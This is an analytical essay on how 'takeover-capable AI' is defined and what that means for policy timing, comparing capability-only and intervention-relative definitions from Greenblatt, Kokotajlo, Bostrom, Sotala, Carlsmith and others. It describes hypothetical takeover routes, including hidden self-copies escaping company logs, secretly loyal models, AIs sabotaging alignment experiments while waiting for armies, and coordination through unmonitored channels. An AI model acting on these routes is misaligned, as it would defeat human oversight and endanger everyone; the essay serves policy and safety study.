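# Takeover-capable AI: how the threshold is defined and what it means for the timing of policy

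## What the term is meant to mark

In AI safety research, takeover-capable AI means artificial intelligence past the threshold at which a takeover is a realistic possibility. In a takeover, AI systems, or a small group of people using them, gain control over the world's affairs that the rest of humanity cannot reverse. Researchers mostly use the term to discuss how many years remain before such systems exist and what governments and AI companies need to have finished by then. They disagree about where the threshold lies, and some of that disagreement would remain even if they shared one forecast of AI progress, because they define the threshold differently.

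Suppose an AI company lets its own model write much of the code that runs its data centre, and the model uses that position to start copies of itself that don't appear in the company's logs. Safety researchers call this a rogue deployment, meaning that copies of an AI are running on a company's computers outside the company's oversight. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes one route to something like it, in which AI agents write malware that gets into the development infrastructure, and harmful capabilities then grow unchecked on the developer's servers. In this example, the company's staff won't notice the copies. If left undisturbed for eight months, the copies would build a stronger successor and, through it, take so much control that nobody could take it back. An outside security team could find and wipe every copy within three weeks, but nobody has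 called the team. Is this AI takeover-capable?

Two people can agree on the number of copies, the skill of the model and the competence of the team, yet disagree about whether the AI is takeover-capable. One says it is, because it would win as things stand. The other says it isn't, because a phone call and three weeks of work would stop it. They differ on whether a response that people could make, but haven't made, should count when judging what the AI can do.

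The two people would agree if the case were slightly different. If the team already inspects the data centre every month, both answer no, because the inspections are part of the world as it stands. If the copies have spread to machines that no team can reach, both answer yes. They disagree only in the period between these two situations, which is also when a government would be deciding whether to act.

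### Takeover by AI systems and takeover by people

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales defines takeover more narrowly than the definition above. He reserves the word for cases where AI systems actively seize power and disempower humanity in doing so. He sets aside cases where a group of humans uses AI to seize power over everyone else, and cases where AI makes the world so complex that people can no longer understand or steer it.

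Bales points out that an argument for human disempowerment must show that humans would lose power, as well as that AI systems would gain a lot of it. He distinguishes three ways humans could lose power. Domination is illegitimate power to get people to do what they otherwise wouldn't. A good basketball coach has power over the players but doesn't dominate them, because the coach uses it with their consent and for their benefit. Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build a decent life, including their ability to get food and shelter and to form friendships. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence, as a species, over the decisions that shape civilisation. Takeover in this report's sense is closest to disenfranchisement. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely strong AI systems, and he considers the case for expecting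 such systems speculative.

If one person ruled the world through an army of obedient AIs, humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, even if nobody else had a say, because a human would still be making the decisions. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a study of how a small group could use AI to seize power, describes how such a ruler might emerge. A chief executive secretly instructs the company's AI workforce to make the next generation of systems loyal to him. That generation builds the same loyalty into its successors, until secretly loyal systems run military hardware and stage a coup. The human route matters for setting a threshold because the person in charge supplies things the AI may lack, such as legal authority and a reason for everyone else to cooperate. A model that would fail on its own might well succeed with the backing of a head of government.

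Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, a thread of his short posts, he counts it as takeover when misaligned AIs (AIs whose aims differ from those their developers intended) acquire resources by mostly illegitimate means. This needn't involve violence. Carefully planned capture of governments would qualify if citizens and leaders would strongly object once they understood it, and many humans might survive with some share of the resources. He does not count a world in which people knowingly employ misaligned AIs for wages, and the AIs form a cartel and end up owning nearly everything through trade. A definition based on irreversibility would count that too if nobody could undo the cartel's position. Greenblatt doesn't expect this route to matter much, but the example shows that "takeover" can describe either an outcome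 or a way of reaching one.

People often use "loss of control" as a synonym for takeover. In its general sense, it means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. This is roughly the wording of *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, an informal literature review by the blogger miclchen. A takeover can happen without loss of control in this sense, as in the chief executive's coup, where the AIs obey somebody throughout. In the data centre, the company has plainly lost control of some copies, but whether it has a "clear path" to regaining control depends on whether one counts the security team. The dispute about the opening case therefore also arises under this definition.

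*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses a much wider notion of loss of control. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, enough disruption can make humans lose control without any AI gaining it, and systems far below superintelligence can cause that much disruption. The paper adds that the potential for such losses has existed for a long time. Such losses are worth studying, but the potential for them can't serve as the threshold here, because most people think the threshold is still in the future.

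### Capability, propensity and access

Capability is what a system can do, and propensity is what it tends to do. Access is what people have given it, including tools, passwords, computing power and permission to act without approval. In the data centre, the company gave the model the right to change the code that runs the machines. The same model behind a chat window, with no tools, would be just as capable but would have nowhere to put its copies.

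Capability and access are harder to separate in stronger systems, because a system that is good at finding software flaws or talking employees out of their passwords can obtain access that nobody gave it. An estimate of whether a takeover would succeed therefore needs to state what access the AI starts with and allow for any more it could gain.

Propensity is easier to separate from capability. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Cotra describes models that could defeat all of humanity combined "if they were so inclined". A capability threshold leaves open whether they would be. An AI could be takeover-capable for decades and never attempt a takeover. Bales guesses that AI won't insatiably seek power, but he still thinks it worth working out what would follow if it did.

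Capability and propensity are connected, because a system that weighs its chances has more reason to attempt a takeover once the attempt would probably work. Good behaviour from a weak system is therefore poor evidence about a strong one. Propensity is also hard to measure. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship, as its most aligned model, and reported that several kinds of misbehaviour had dropped to about zero. Greenblatt worries that these figures may make the model look better than it is, because training against the misbehaviour a company can detect may produce an AI that misbehaves only when it won't get caught. He has not shown that this happened with Astra, and he asks for independent tests to find out. But the worry helps explain why people who write about takeover want a threshold based on capability. They would like to know when everyone's safety starts to depend on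 a model's intentions, even if no one can yet measure those intentions reliably.

### Four dates

"The date of AI takeover" could refer to at least four different dates, which the data centre case can illustrate with some invented months. Takeover becomes possible in January, when the company finishes training a model that could take over if it tried. The attempt begins in April, when the model starts its hidden copies. The chance to prevent takeover ends with July, because in August the copies reach hardware in several countries and the security team can no longer wipe them all. The takeover is complete the following spring, when the AI gains control of the world's affairs.

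An AI might attempt a takeover before or after it becomes capable of one. If it expects its developer to replace it with a newer model that has different aims, it might try before it has much chance of succeeding. It might also try years after success became possible, or never. The attempt itself could take a long time. *AI takeover*, a page by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, lists steps such as an AI copying itself to other computers, earning money to hire people, and helping robotics companies build robots that it later takes control of. An AI could spend months on any of these before it controlled much.

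Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the last chance to prevent a takeover, which he calls the point of no return, could pass long before any AI has the power to dominate the world.

Read literally, "takeover-capable" refers to the date when takeover becomes possible. A government would usually rather know the date after which it can't prevent a takeover. Much of the argument over definitions is about how far the term's meaning should shift towards that second date.

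### Why anyone wants a threshold

Forecasters want a defined threshold because "powerful AI" is too vague to put a year on. Around the start of 2025, Greenblatt published estimates of when AI would speed up the labour in AI research and development as much as if the human staff worked ten times faster. He gave a 25% chance of this by January 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030. His median estimate was that it would take two more years to reach AI so capable that "immediate AI takeover is very plausible (in the absence of countermeasures)". Simply adding the medians gives about the start of 2032. These estimates are old by the field's standards, and in a later post Greenblatt put his median for the full automation of AI research and development at late 2030 or early 2031. The phrase in brackets matters here because it excludes the work of a security team, and a forecaster who included that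 work would have to name a later date for the same AI progress.

More practically, companies need a threshold to know when their safeguards are due. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, describes how this works in AI developers' safety policies. Painter is policy director at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. A company sets a conditional red line, which requires it to have stronger security or safety measures in place if its models reach a certain capability. The red line is only useful if the company can tell in advance that its models are approaching it. In the invented calendar above, a company that began security work in April, when the copies were already running, would have been better off starting the previous year.

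Lawmakers have the same need and less room for error, since statutes are slow to change. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, which reviews 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, gives the example of American export controls in the 1990s. The rules defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed speed, at first 195 million theoretical operations per second. As computers got faster, officials had to update the figure six times within a decade, and the controls still became steadily less effective at keeping computing power from the country's adversaries. LawAI uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases like this, in which a law targets a stand-in for what lawmakers care about and the stand-in becomes a worse measure of it over time. A legal definition of takeover-capable AI based on a test score would clearly run that risk. One based on what governments could do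 in response would have a different weakness, because its meaning would change whenever governments got better or worse at responding.

*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, proposes that people campaign for action in advance only where waiting for the first warning sign would be too late, because such campaigning is thankless and uses up political capital. The essay holds that takeover by a superintelligence passes this test, because a clever adversary would hide its preparations until it could strike suddenly. Criminals hacking people with freely downloadable AI models fails the test, since there would be time to react after the first attacks. The argument is strongest for an AI that never misjudges when to act, because a weaker system that acted too early would provide the warning that the essay assumes will be missing.

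Even so, someone would have to notice in time. A reader asked Greenblatt what the US government and the public would be able to see between the tenfold speed-up and the point where takeover becomes very plausible. He said he hadn't thought about it much, but that in a fast scenario people like him would learn what was happening within roughly six months. Technology policy staff in Washington might know that AI researchers thought the situation was crazy without giving it much attention. He added that a six-month delay "could be pretty fatal even for us". A warning is much more useful while someone can still send the security team than it is afterwards, so it matters a lot whether the definition takes the team into account.

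Under a capability-only definition, an AI is takeover-capable if a takeover attempt would be likely enough to succeed, assuming the world stays as it is and humans do nothing new in response. Under an intervention-relative definition, an AI is takeover-capable if a stated set of human actions, taken within a stated time, could no longer prevent a takeover.

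## Definitions based on the AI's capabilities alone

One inequality covers the whole family of capability-only definitions. An AI is takeover-capable if

P(takeover succeeds | the AI attempts it, W) > b

W is the world in which the attempt takes place, and b is the bar, the probability above which the label applies. The vertical line means "given that", so the formula doesn't depend on whether the AI would ever make the attempt. A forecast of takeover, by contrast, has to allow for AIs that never become able to take over and for AIs that could but don't try. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), for example, Greenblatt put the chance of some kind of AI takeover by 2040 at around 35 or 40%.

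Whoever uses the formula has to supply most of its contents, even though it looks like a test of the AI. They have to choose b and describe W in some detail, including what access the AI starts with, how good the world's defences are, which other AI systems exist and which people would help. They also have to decide what counts as success, because the best-known definitions differ on that.

Changing only the bar, b, can move the threshold date a long way. Suppose a company finishes a new model every six months, and five successive models would have a 2%, 8%, 20%, 45% and 80% chance of taking over if they tried (the figures are invented). The first takeover-capable model is the third if b is 10%, the fourth if b is 25%, and the fifth if b is 50%. Two people who agree on every probability can therefore disagree by a year about when the threshold is reached, if one sets b at 10% and the other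 at 50%. Carlsmith (2024) notes in a footnote to *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that there may be no specific moment at which an AI gains the ability to take over, only a succession of systems that are each more likely to succeed.

There is no mathematical reason to prefer one probability threshold over another. A forecaster may be happy with 50%, above which a takeover attempt is more likely to succeed than fail. A government would probably want a much lower threshold, since few people would accept a 20% chance of permanently losing control of the world just because the attempt would more likely fail.

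### World domination, or ten million deaths

The best-known threshold of this kind is decisive strategic advantage, a term from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) quotes Bostrom's definition, under which an AI has this advantage if its technology and other assets are sufficient for it to achieve "complete world domination". The definition doesn't specify a probability of success. The word "sufficient" suggests that success must be nearly certain, although people who use the term rarely apply it that strictly.

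*Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, adds that what counts as such an advantage depends on the agent's situation. A technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry also suggests that domination may require much more than destruction, since it may require a position that no existing or future attack could overturn. An AI that killed nearly everyone with an engineered disease, then stopped running because nobody was left to maintain the power stations, would have ended civilisation without dominating the world. On a strict reading, it would never have had a decisive strategic advantage.

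Sotala proposes a lower bar, which he calls a major strategic advantage. An AI has one if its advantages let it pose a catastrophic risk, meaning serious damage to human well-being on a global scale and at least ten million deaths. He sets the bar lower partly because an AI might act long before it could dominate the world. If two AIs could each take over given enough time to prepare, each risks the other acting first. Suppose one has a 10% chance of success if it acts today and a 40% chance if it can prepare for another year, but there is an 80% chance that its rival acts during that year and shuts it out. Waiting then gives it a 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%, chance, so it does better to act now. In one of Sotala's scenarios, many weak AIs reason like this, and several do catastrophic damage before people contain them. He adds that the resulting turmoil could make it harder for institutions to coordinate,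 and so make a later AI project more likely to go wrong.

These are good reasons to care about a major strategic advantage, but it is a poor threshold for takeover. As Sotala points out, a person of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if they had authority over a nuclear power's arsenal. That person could kill far more than ten million people but would have no way to rule the survivors.

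A definition based on decisive strategic advantage has the opposite weakness, because it can miss real takeovers. Sotala describes a gradual takeover in which companies and governments hand more and more functions to AI systems because the systems are profitable and good at the work, until the AIs make all the decisions. He classifies this as a major strategic advantage, not a decisive one. People could permanently lose control this way even if no AI was ever able to conquer the world.

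Both terms also leave open which skills an AI would need. Sotala argues that superintelligence isn't the only dangerous case, since an AI could be mediocre at most things and still have the few "crucial capabilities" that a takeover requires. He concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, and says there are no doubt others. How much skill counts as dangerous depends on the world's defenses. For example, an AI that can design a disease poses a major risk if the world is bad at stopping outbreaks, but a smaller one otherwise. So even a threshold defined skill by skill needs a description of W.

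### One AI alone, or several together

So far "the AI" has been a single thing. Carlsmith uses decisive strategic advantage to mean, roughly, the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying to, and he distinguishes four ways in which AI systems could have it:

- **Unilateral:** one AI agent could take over without the cooperation of any other AI agent.
- **Coordination:** a set of AI agents would succeed if they worked together, and they are able to work together.
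- **Short-term correlation:** nearly all humans would lose power if a set of AI agents all sought power in harmful ways within a fairly short period, even without coordinating.
- **Long-term correlation:** the same would happen even if the agents' bids for power were spread over a fairly long period.

The length of the period matters because people can recover. If an AI escapes from a company and starts copying itself across server farms, and an unrelated AI does the same in another country a few days later, people face two emergencies at once. If the escapes come six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second begins. Carlsmith therefore thinks a world vulnerable over the long period is easier to avoid than one vulnerable over the short period.

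Roughly, he counts AIs as one agent if they come from the same lineage and aim for the same outcomes in the world. Copies of one model qualify if their goals don't depend on which copy they are, and so does a successor that the model trained to share those goals. Models from two different companies don't qualify, even if their goals are similar. By this definition, a million copies could take over "alone". In the data centre case, the hidden copies and the stronger successor they build would be a single agent if the successor kept their goals.

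Carlsmith then considers a claim that complicates any threshold applied to one model at a time. The claim is that people will at some point build an AI agent so powerful that only other powerful AI agents can stop it from having a decisive advantage. Defending against a superintelligent hacker might take a superintelligent defender, and supervising an assistant nobody understands might take another AI that understands it. He isn't certain of the claim, because AI tools that aren't agents could do some of the defending, as could technology whose workings people can verify, and some kinds of defence may be easier than attack. But he finds the situation "worryingly hard to avoid".

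If he is right, W will contain AI defenders, and they may keep every individual model below the threshold indefinitely. The defenders and the AI they restrain could still take over together if they were able to coordinate, perhaps through channels that people don't monitor. Then someone who tested the models one by one would find no takeover-capable AI, even though people would lose control if the AIs joined forces.

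Even if AIs don't cooperate, a threshold for single models is a poor measure of the total danger from several. Suppose four companies each have a model with a 20% chance of taking over, so all fall below a 25% threshold. If all four tried once and their chances were independent, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, since an early failure would put people on guard, and early chaos might help the next attempt.

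How much this matters depends on whether different AIs would act together. In his interview with Greenblatt, Patel said he could see why AIs trained as a team might cooperate, but doubted that billions of instances from rival model families would join one uprising. Greenblatt answered that models inherit traits from earlier models. As he recalled it, Google DeepMind found that its models were oddly despondent about their failures and traced the trait to the data used to start their training. The trait survived even when staff filtered out every visibly despondent example. If the account is accurate, it is decent evidence that a trait can pass unnoticed from one generation of a company's models to the next. It is weaker evidence about rival companies, though Greenblatt thinks their models have partly shared ancestry and that firms may one day trade their AIs' stored memories.

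### Greenblatt's 25% definition

Greenblatt once defined takeover-capable AI, in a footnote, as AI that would have a better than 25% chance of taking over if it wanted to and "if no other actors had access to powerful AI systems". In the formula, b is 25%, and W is the actual world without anyone else's powerful AI. He also counted indirect routes. The AI might escape, build a more powerful AI that it controlled and take over through that, or it might help its developers seize power or partner with an adversary of the United States.

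The clause about other actors is understandable, since a very dangerous model could otherwise stay below 25% for as long as AI defenders were able to stop it. Leaving the defenders out gives an idea of what the model could do if nothing of similar strength opposed it.

A commenter objected that whether an AI met the definition depended mostly on the clause assuming that nobody else will have powerful AI. Under that assumption, a leading AI company could keep improving its models without a competitor, and once it had developed something much stronger, it would have a huge advantage over the rest of the world. One could then reasonably give the company a better than 25% chance of taking over, if it wanted to. The same applies to a rival state in that position.

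Greenblatt counted indirect takeovers, including those in which an AI helps its developers grab power and those that go through a stronger AI. The company's present model would help to build the stronger AI, so it seems to be takeover-capable already under this definition, although it may be far from able to take over by itself.

Comparing the model with a worse one shows the problem with this definition. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the company, given its guaranteed monopoly, would have a 30% chance of taking over if it started from today's model and a 28% chance if it started from last year's. Both models meet the definition, but using the newer one adds only two percentage points. Nearly all of the 30% comes from the monopoly that the definition assumes.

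Distinguishing tools from assistants doesn't resolve this difficulty. The commenter considered the possibility that current AI can't really "assist" or "partner" with anyone because people merely use it as a tool. But an agent that carries out a long project on someone's instructions is arguably both a tool and an assistant, and the label doesn't change the chance that the project succeeds.

The commenter's best guess at a fix was to keep the 25% and require that the original AIs themselves end up holding power. People could help them, and the AIs could manipulate people who believed the AIs were working for them. The commenter thought this would clearly exclude the AI systems of the time, and doubted that it was what Greenblatt had meant. Greenblatt agreed that his definition was problematic and made the situation hard to reason about. He then proposed a different one, based on whether human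 institutions could still prevent the takeover.

The revised definition answers the objection. The power a company gets from its monopoly counts toward today's model only if the model could take that power from the company. The definition also needs a rule about successors, since an AI that built a stronger system and then lost control of it would not have taken over anything. Carlsmith's way of counting agents supplies one, because it treats a successor that keeps the original AI's goals as the same agent. The revised definition works less well when people are the ones who want to take over.

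### A coup with an AI's help

Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups (April 2025) considers AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. It identifies three things that would make a coup easier. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could build AI with a secret loyalty, as the chief executive in the earlier example does. A few people could also have exclusive access to the strongest systems and use them to plan, hack and design weapons. The first two, unlike exclusive access, are dangerous only once governments, armies or other key institutions use the AI.

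All three weaken an old safeguard, which is that anyone seizing power needs other people's cooperation. Carlsmith notes that no human today could take over the world without it, and Forethought that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers who might refuse. This safeguard could disappear without anybody planning a coup. In one of Forethought's examples, a government under military pressure rushes to buy robot soldiers. Their makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out illegal orders.

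Greenblatt's original definition covers all of this, since he included helping developers seize power as one of the routes to takeover. Under the repaired definition, whether a case counts depends on who could keep power afterwards.

Suppose a ruler has replaced the army and the civil service with AI, so that only the AI's obedience keeps the ruler in office. If the AI tried to keep the power for itself, it would very likely succeed, so it meets the repaired definition even if it stays loyal forever. Forethought also allows for the possibility that a coup works for a while before the AI that made it possible turns out to have been deceiving the plotters.

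Suppose a small group has exclusive access to an AI that runs on servers the group can switch off. The AI designs the group's weapons and plans its campaign, and human troops carry it out. That may not take many troops, because past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. The AI doesn't meet the repaired definition, because the group would switch it off if it tried to take over for itself. But if the group seizes the country that leads in AI and then uses that lead to dominate all the others, which Forethought thinks is possible, the rest of humanity has permanently lost control. This is a takeover in the ordinary sense, and the repaired definition leaves out the AI that made it possible.

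It can also be hard to tell who holds the power. Sotala imagines Google following the advice of a strategy AI that has made the company ever more powerful. The AI nudges Google into questionable steps and quietly sabotages other people's AI projects, until Google dominates the world. Executives still approve everything, but Sotala classes the AI as "confined but effectively in control". Elsewhere he describes an adviser that has never been wrong, so nobody will risk their job by going against it. Whether such executives could overrule the AI depends on their nerve and career prospects as well as on the AI.

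A better approach is to estimate separately the AI's chance of taking over for itself and a particular group's chance of taking over with the AI's help. The group's chance with the AI should then be compared with its chance without it. A head of state with a loyal army already has some chance of seizing lasting power, and without the comparison the army's contribution would be attributed to the AI, much as the monopoly's contribution was attributed to the present model.

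### A robot army that people built

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt described a route to takeover that he called the "sudden robot coup". The United States and China each build a vast army of autonomous robots to compete with the other. Everyone can see this happening, and many people are pleased. Then the AIs that run the armies seize power. Greenblatt said this route doesn't require very superhuman capabilities, because people have already supplied the weapons.

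The AIs might win even while human forces still looked stronger, because they could coordinate extremely well and use cyberattacks to disrupt the human response. Greenblatt thinks a remote off switch would be awkward to engineer, because it has to resist tampering by a very clever AI, and the AI must also be unable to shield it from the signal that triggers it. In the scenario he gave Patel, a loyal AI raises the alarm, but by then AI operates everywhere, and the only effective response would be to shut down the computers on which the AIs run.

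A problem for capability-only definitions is that an AI can cross the threshold without improving. The same model might have a 1% chance of taking over if it can act only through a chat window, but a 40% chance if it commands a robot army. If the threshold is 25%, a defence ministry could push the model past it by signing a contract that puts it in command. Evaluators who fixed W, the state of the world, on the day the company released the model would still call it safe after that. If they update W as the world changes, the label is accurate, but the date of the threshold then depends on military purchasing as well as on AI research.

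An evaluator could instead treat the army as something the AI might obtain by waiting. In the takeover story that Greenblatt suggests may be the most plausible, the AIs sabotage experiments that would reveal their real aims but otherwise do excellent work, including curing diseases, while people hand them factories, robots and finally armies. They might act openly only if humans became an obstacle. If an "attempt" can include years of waiting, even a fairly modest system could have a good chance of success, as long as the models that replaced it had the same aims. So W has to include a time limit and specify how much of what people are likely to give the AI in that time counts as part of the attempt.

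### What the phrase can still mean

In a strict sense of "capability alone", an AI would qualify if its chance of success exceeded b in every plausible world, including one where it began with almost no access and faced alert, well-equipped defenders. The details of W would then hardly matter. This is close to the idea of superintelligence in the older literature, which, Sotala observes, lets people assume near-omnipotence and skip awkward questions about context. Such an AI would deserve to be called takeover-capable, but a government that waited for one before acting would fail to address the cases of the robot army and both kinds of coup.

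The loosest sense requires only that the AI's chance of taking over exceed b in some plausible world. A modest model meets this requirement if, in one such world, someone gives it control of an army. This sense is useful as a warning about what not to hand over to an AI, but it doesn't distinguish well between models because many would qualify.

Between these extremes, calling an AI takeover-capable requires specifying the world, W. With W fixed, evaluators can say that one model is more dangerous than its predecessor and track the difference over time. But they can't assume that the danger rises whenever capability does. Greenblatt told 80,000 Hours that the smartest current AI's chance of taking over could fall from year to year if countermeasures improved faster than the models. The same unchanged model could then be takeover-capable one year but no longer takeover-capable two years later.

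Even with a complete description of W, experts have to estimate the AI's chances of taking over, since nobody can run the trial. Greenblatt says that one big source of disagreement is how much intellectual work helps with a takeover, compared with physical things such as missiles. Two experts could accept the same hacking and persuasion test results for a model, agree on everything in W, and still put its chances of taking over at 5% and 50%.

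Under most of these definitions, the AI in the data centre case clearly counts as takeover-capable, but only because W leaves out the security team. If W includes a visit from the team, the AI doesn't count. But the definition then no longer depends on capability alone, because whoever applies it has to decide which human responses to include and how long people have to make them.

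## Definitions that ask whether institutions could still prevent it

In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo argues that people choosing careers in AI safety should plan around the point of no return, which he defines as the day when those working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. These people often start by guessing the year in which AI will take over. Someone who guesses 2035 might decide that a degree ending in 2031 leaves enough time to be useful. Kokotajlo objects that even if the guess is right, there might be nothing useful left to do by 2031.

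He gives three examples. In the first, a superhuman AI agent is still safely confined, but nobody knows how to align it and other developers will soon build their own. There isn't time to convince them of the danger, and the only defence against their AIs would be another unaligned AI. The AI takeover might take years, but it is already too late to prevent. In the second, fairly weak AIs have spread through the economy and make so much money that nobody can win the political fight to slow development. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously.

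Only the confined agent is close to being takeover-capable. In the other two examples, people run out of options while the AI is still weak, so an evaluator testing the models would find nothing alarming. Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord making a similar point about existential risk in general. The effects of climate change are so delayed that people could pass a point of no return long before the worst harm arrives, so Ord focuses on when people can still act.

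### The ball and the net

A commenter on Kokotajlo's post accepted the practical advice but objected that there is no such date until someone specifies what people are able to do. The commenter's example asks when it becomes too late to stop a one-kilogram ball falling towards the ground. The ball gains 9.8 units of momentum every second, so a net that can absorb up to X units has to catch it within X/9.8 seconds. (The commenter writes "force", but the correct quantity is momentum.) A net that absorbs 9.8 units gives people one second and a net twice as strong gives them two, so the question has no answer until someone specifies the net.

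Governments cannot use the point of no return to decide how strong their safeguards should be, because its timing depends partly on the safeguards they already have. Suppose a government wants to know how long it has before it must create an emergency power to shut down data centres. The answer depends partly on whether it already has that power.

Another commenter pointed out that people "could", in a sense, always type out the code of a safe superintelligence. If that counts, there is hardly ever a point of no return, so the definition has to exclude actions that are possible in principle but have almost no chance of happening.

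Kokotajlo agreed that the date is relative, and said his post had already made it relative to a "we", a group with some influence that it could lose. His critic replied that people lose influence through countless causes, so there is probably no identifiable moment when it all goes wrong. The critic said that people lost some when OpenAI launched, and some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop his other work in 1960 to work on alignment, and that a pessimist should think most of the loss has already happened. Kokotajlo answered that his definition rules this out, because he measures the loss against the influence people have now.

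That reply has an awkward consequence. To use invented numbers, suppose a group's influence halves every two years, and the point of no return comes when the group has only a tenth of the influence it had when it started measuring. A group that starts in 2020 will put the date in 2026. If it starts again in 2024 from its reduced level, it will put the date in 2030. Each time it starts again, it will find that it has more than six years left, however little influence it still has.

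This problem can be solved by fixing the standard in advance, stating which actions count and how low they must bring the risk. The critic is right that no date exists without those choices, but Kokotajlo's practical point still holds, because for almost any reasonable choice the date comes before the AI rules anything. People's influence needn't fall steadily, though. Another commenter observed that people today are trying to shape outcomes they can't see, and that later they will know more and may be able to do more.

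### Losing influence without a takeover attempt

Kokotajlo acknowledged that people might lose control gradually over several years, and that this might already have begun. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen even if no AI ever sought power.

The argument starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason is that these systems can't run without people. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A state that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has some reason to listen to them.

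If AI does the work more cheaply, institutions have less reason to serve people. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that don't. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has little incentive to keep its citizens represented. Sharing out that revenue would support citizens' incomes, but it would also make them dependent on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people protect their economic position by relying more heavily on a government they are losing influence over.

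This process might not look like a catastrophe at first. People might grow richer for years while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. According to the paper, this loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, and could end in extinction if people could no longer secure land, energy and food.

As in Sotala's gradual takeover, nobody tries to take over, so a capability-only definition doesn't cover this case. An intervention-relative definition can cover it if it treats any permanent loss of human control as the outcome to prevent, whether or not an AI was trying to cause it.

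The time limit is a problem, though. A security team might need three weeks to wipe hidden copies of an AI, but restoring people's place in the economy would take years even if everyone agreed to it. If the response has to be finished within a few months, society would pass the threshold almost from the start, when voters might still have decades to change course. If the response only has to begin within a few months, society would pass the threshold much later.

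The process also undermines the institutions that would have to stop it. As companies profit from replacing people, they can spend more on influencing governments and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues discuss limits such as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and restrictions on AI systems owning assets, but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value a limit gives up, the more people gain by evading it, and countries that adopt strict limits may fall behind those that don't. They write that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. If a definition counted only interventions that somebody has already planned, the world would be past the threshold today, even though current AI systems couldn't take over anything. The lack of a plan is better read as ignorance about where the threshold lies, and the paper lists the process's tipping points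 as an open research question.

Larsen argues in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* that the concept combines several threats whose solutions have little to do with each other. He reasons that if AIs faithfully serve some human owners, they will compete on their owners' behalf and hand over whatever is left. For that to end badly, something else has to go wrong, such as the competition using up everything there was to hand over, the AIs turning out to be unfaithful, or the competition ruining the planet early on. A commenter replied that the phrase "human owners" hides the problem, because companies and states consist of people but have interests of their own, and AI could help them gain power over people in general.

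The commenter has a point about companies and states, but Larsen's division of the problem is more useful for setting a threshold. An institution that could stop one of his threats might be unable to stop another, so "could people still prevent it?" may have three different answers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) adds that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose power. If the upheaval delayed AI development, institutions would have more time to recover.

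### Greenblatt's later definition, clause by clause

Greenblatt replaced his 25% definition with one that takes the human response into account. Under the new definition, an AI is takeover-capable once "plausible interventions on known human controlled institutions", made within a few months, "no longer suffice" to stop a "plausible takeover". He meant the threshold to mark the point after which making the situation clear to the world would be much less useful and human-controlled institutions could no longer easily get a say in what happens.

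In the notation used for the capability-only definitions, the AI qualifies if

min over R of P(takeover succeeds | the AI attempts it, W, R) > b

R is a response that people could plausibly make in the time allowed, and "min" means taking the response that leaves the lowest risk. W is still the state of the world and b is still the bar, so the new definition also requires choosing both.

"Plausible interventions" must exclude miracles, such as someone typing out the code for a safe superintelligence. It is less clear how drastic an intervention may be. Greenblatt elsewhere spoke of "aggressive intervention" by many parties, so a government sending soldiers into a data centre would presumably count. An intervention can also be plausible without being likely.

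**"Known human controlled institutions"** are the bodies that the interventions act on, such as AI companies, ministries and armies. A government that forces a company to tighten its security is intervening on a known institution. If the AI has moved to servers rented under false names, there may be no institution left to intervene on. It is unclear who has to know about an institution for it to count as "known". A secret military AI project is under human control, but foreign governments can't do much about a project they haven't heard of. It can also be hard for outsiders to tell whether an institution is "human controlled". In Sotala's story, Google's executives approve whatever their AI adviser suggests, so an outsider would wrongly count the company among the institutions able to respond.

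**"Within a few months"** is the response window. A longer window makes the threshold later, because people can do more in it. The security team in the data centre case needs three weeks, so with a two-week window the AI is takeover-capable as soon as it starts hiding copies, but with a three-month window it isn't. Extending the window only helps until it is as long as the AI needs to take over. If the AI can finish in two months, a definition that allows people six gives them no extra time.

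**"Plausible takeover"** has no numerical threshold. If the best response would cut the risk from 90% to 30%, most people would say that takeover was still plausible and that the response had failed. If it would cut the risk to 2%, they would probably say it had worked. Someone has to choose a threshold between those figures, just as with the 25% definition.

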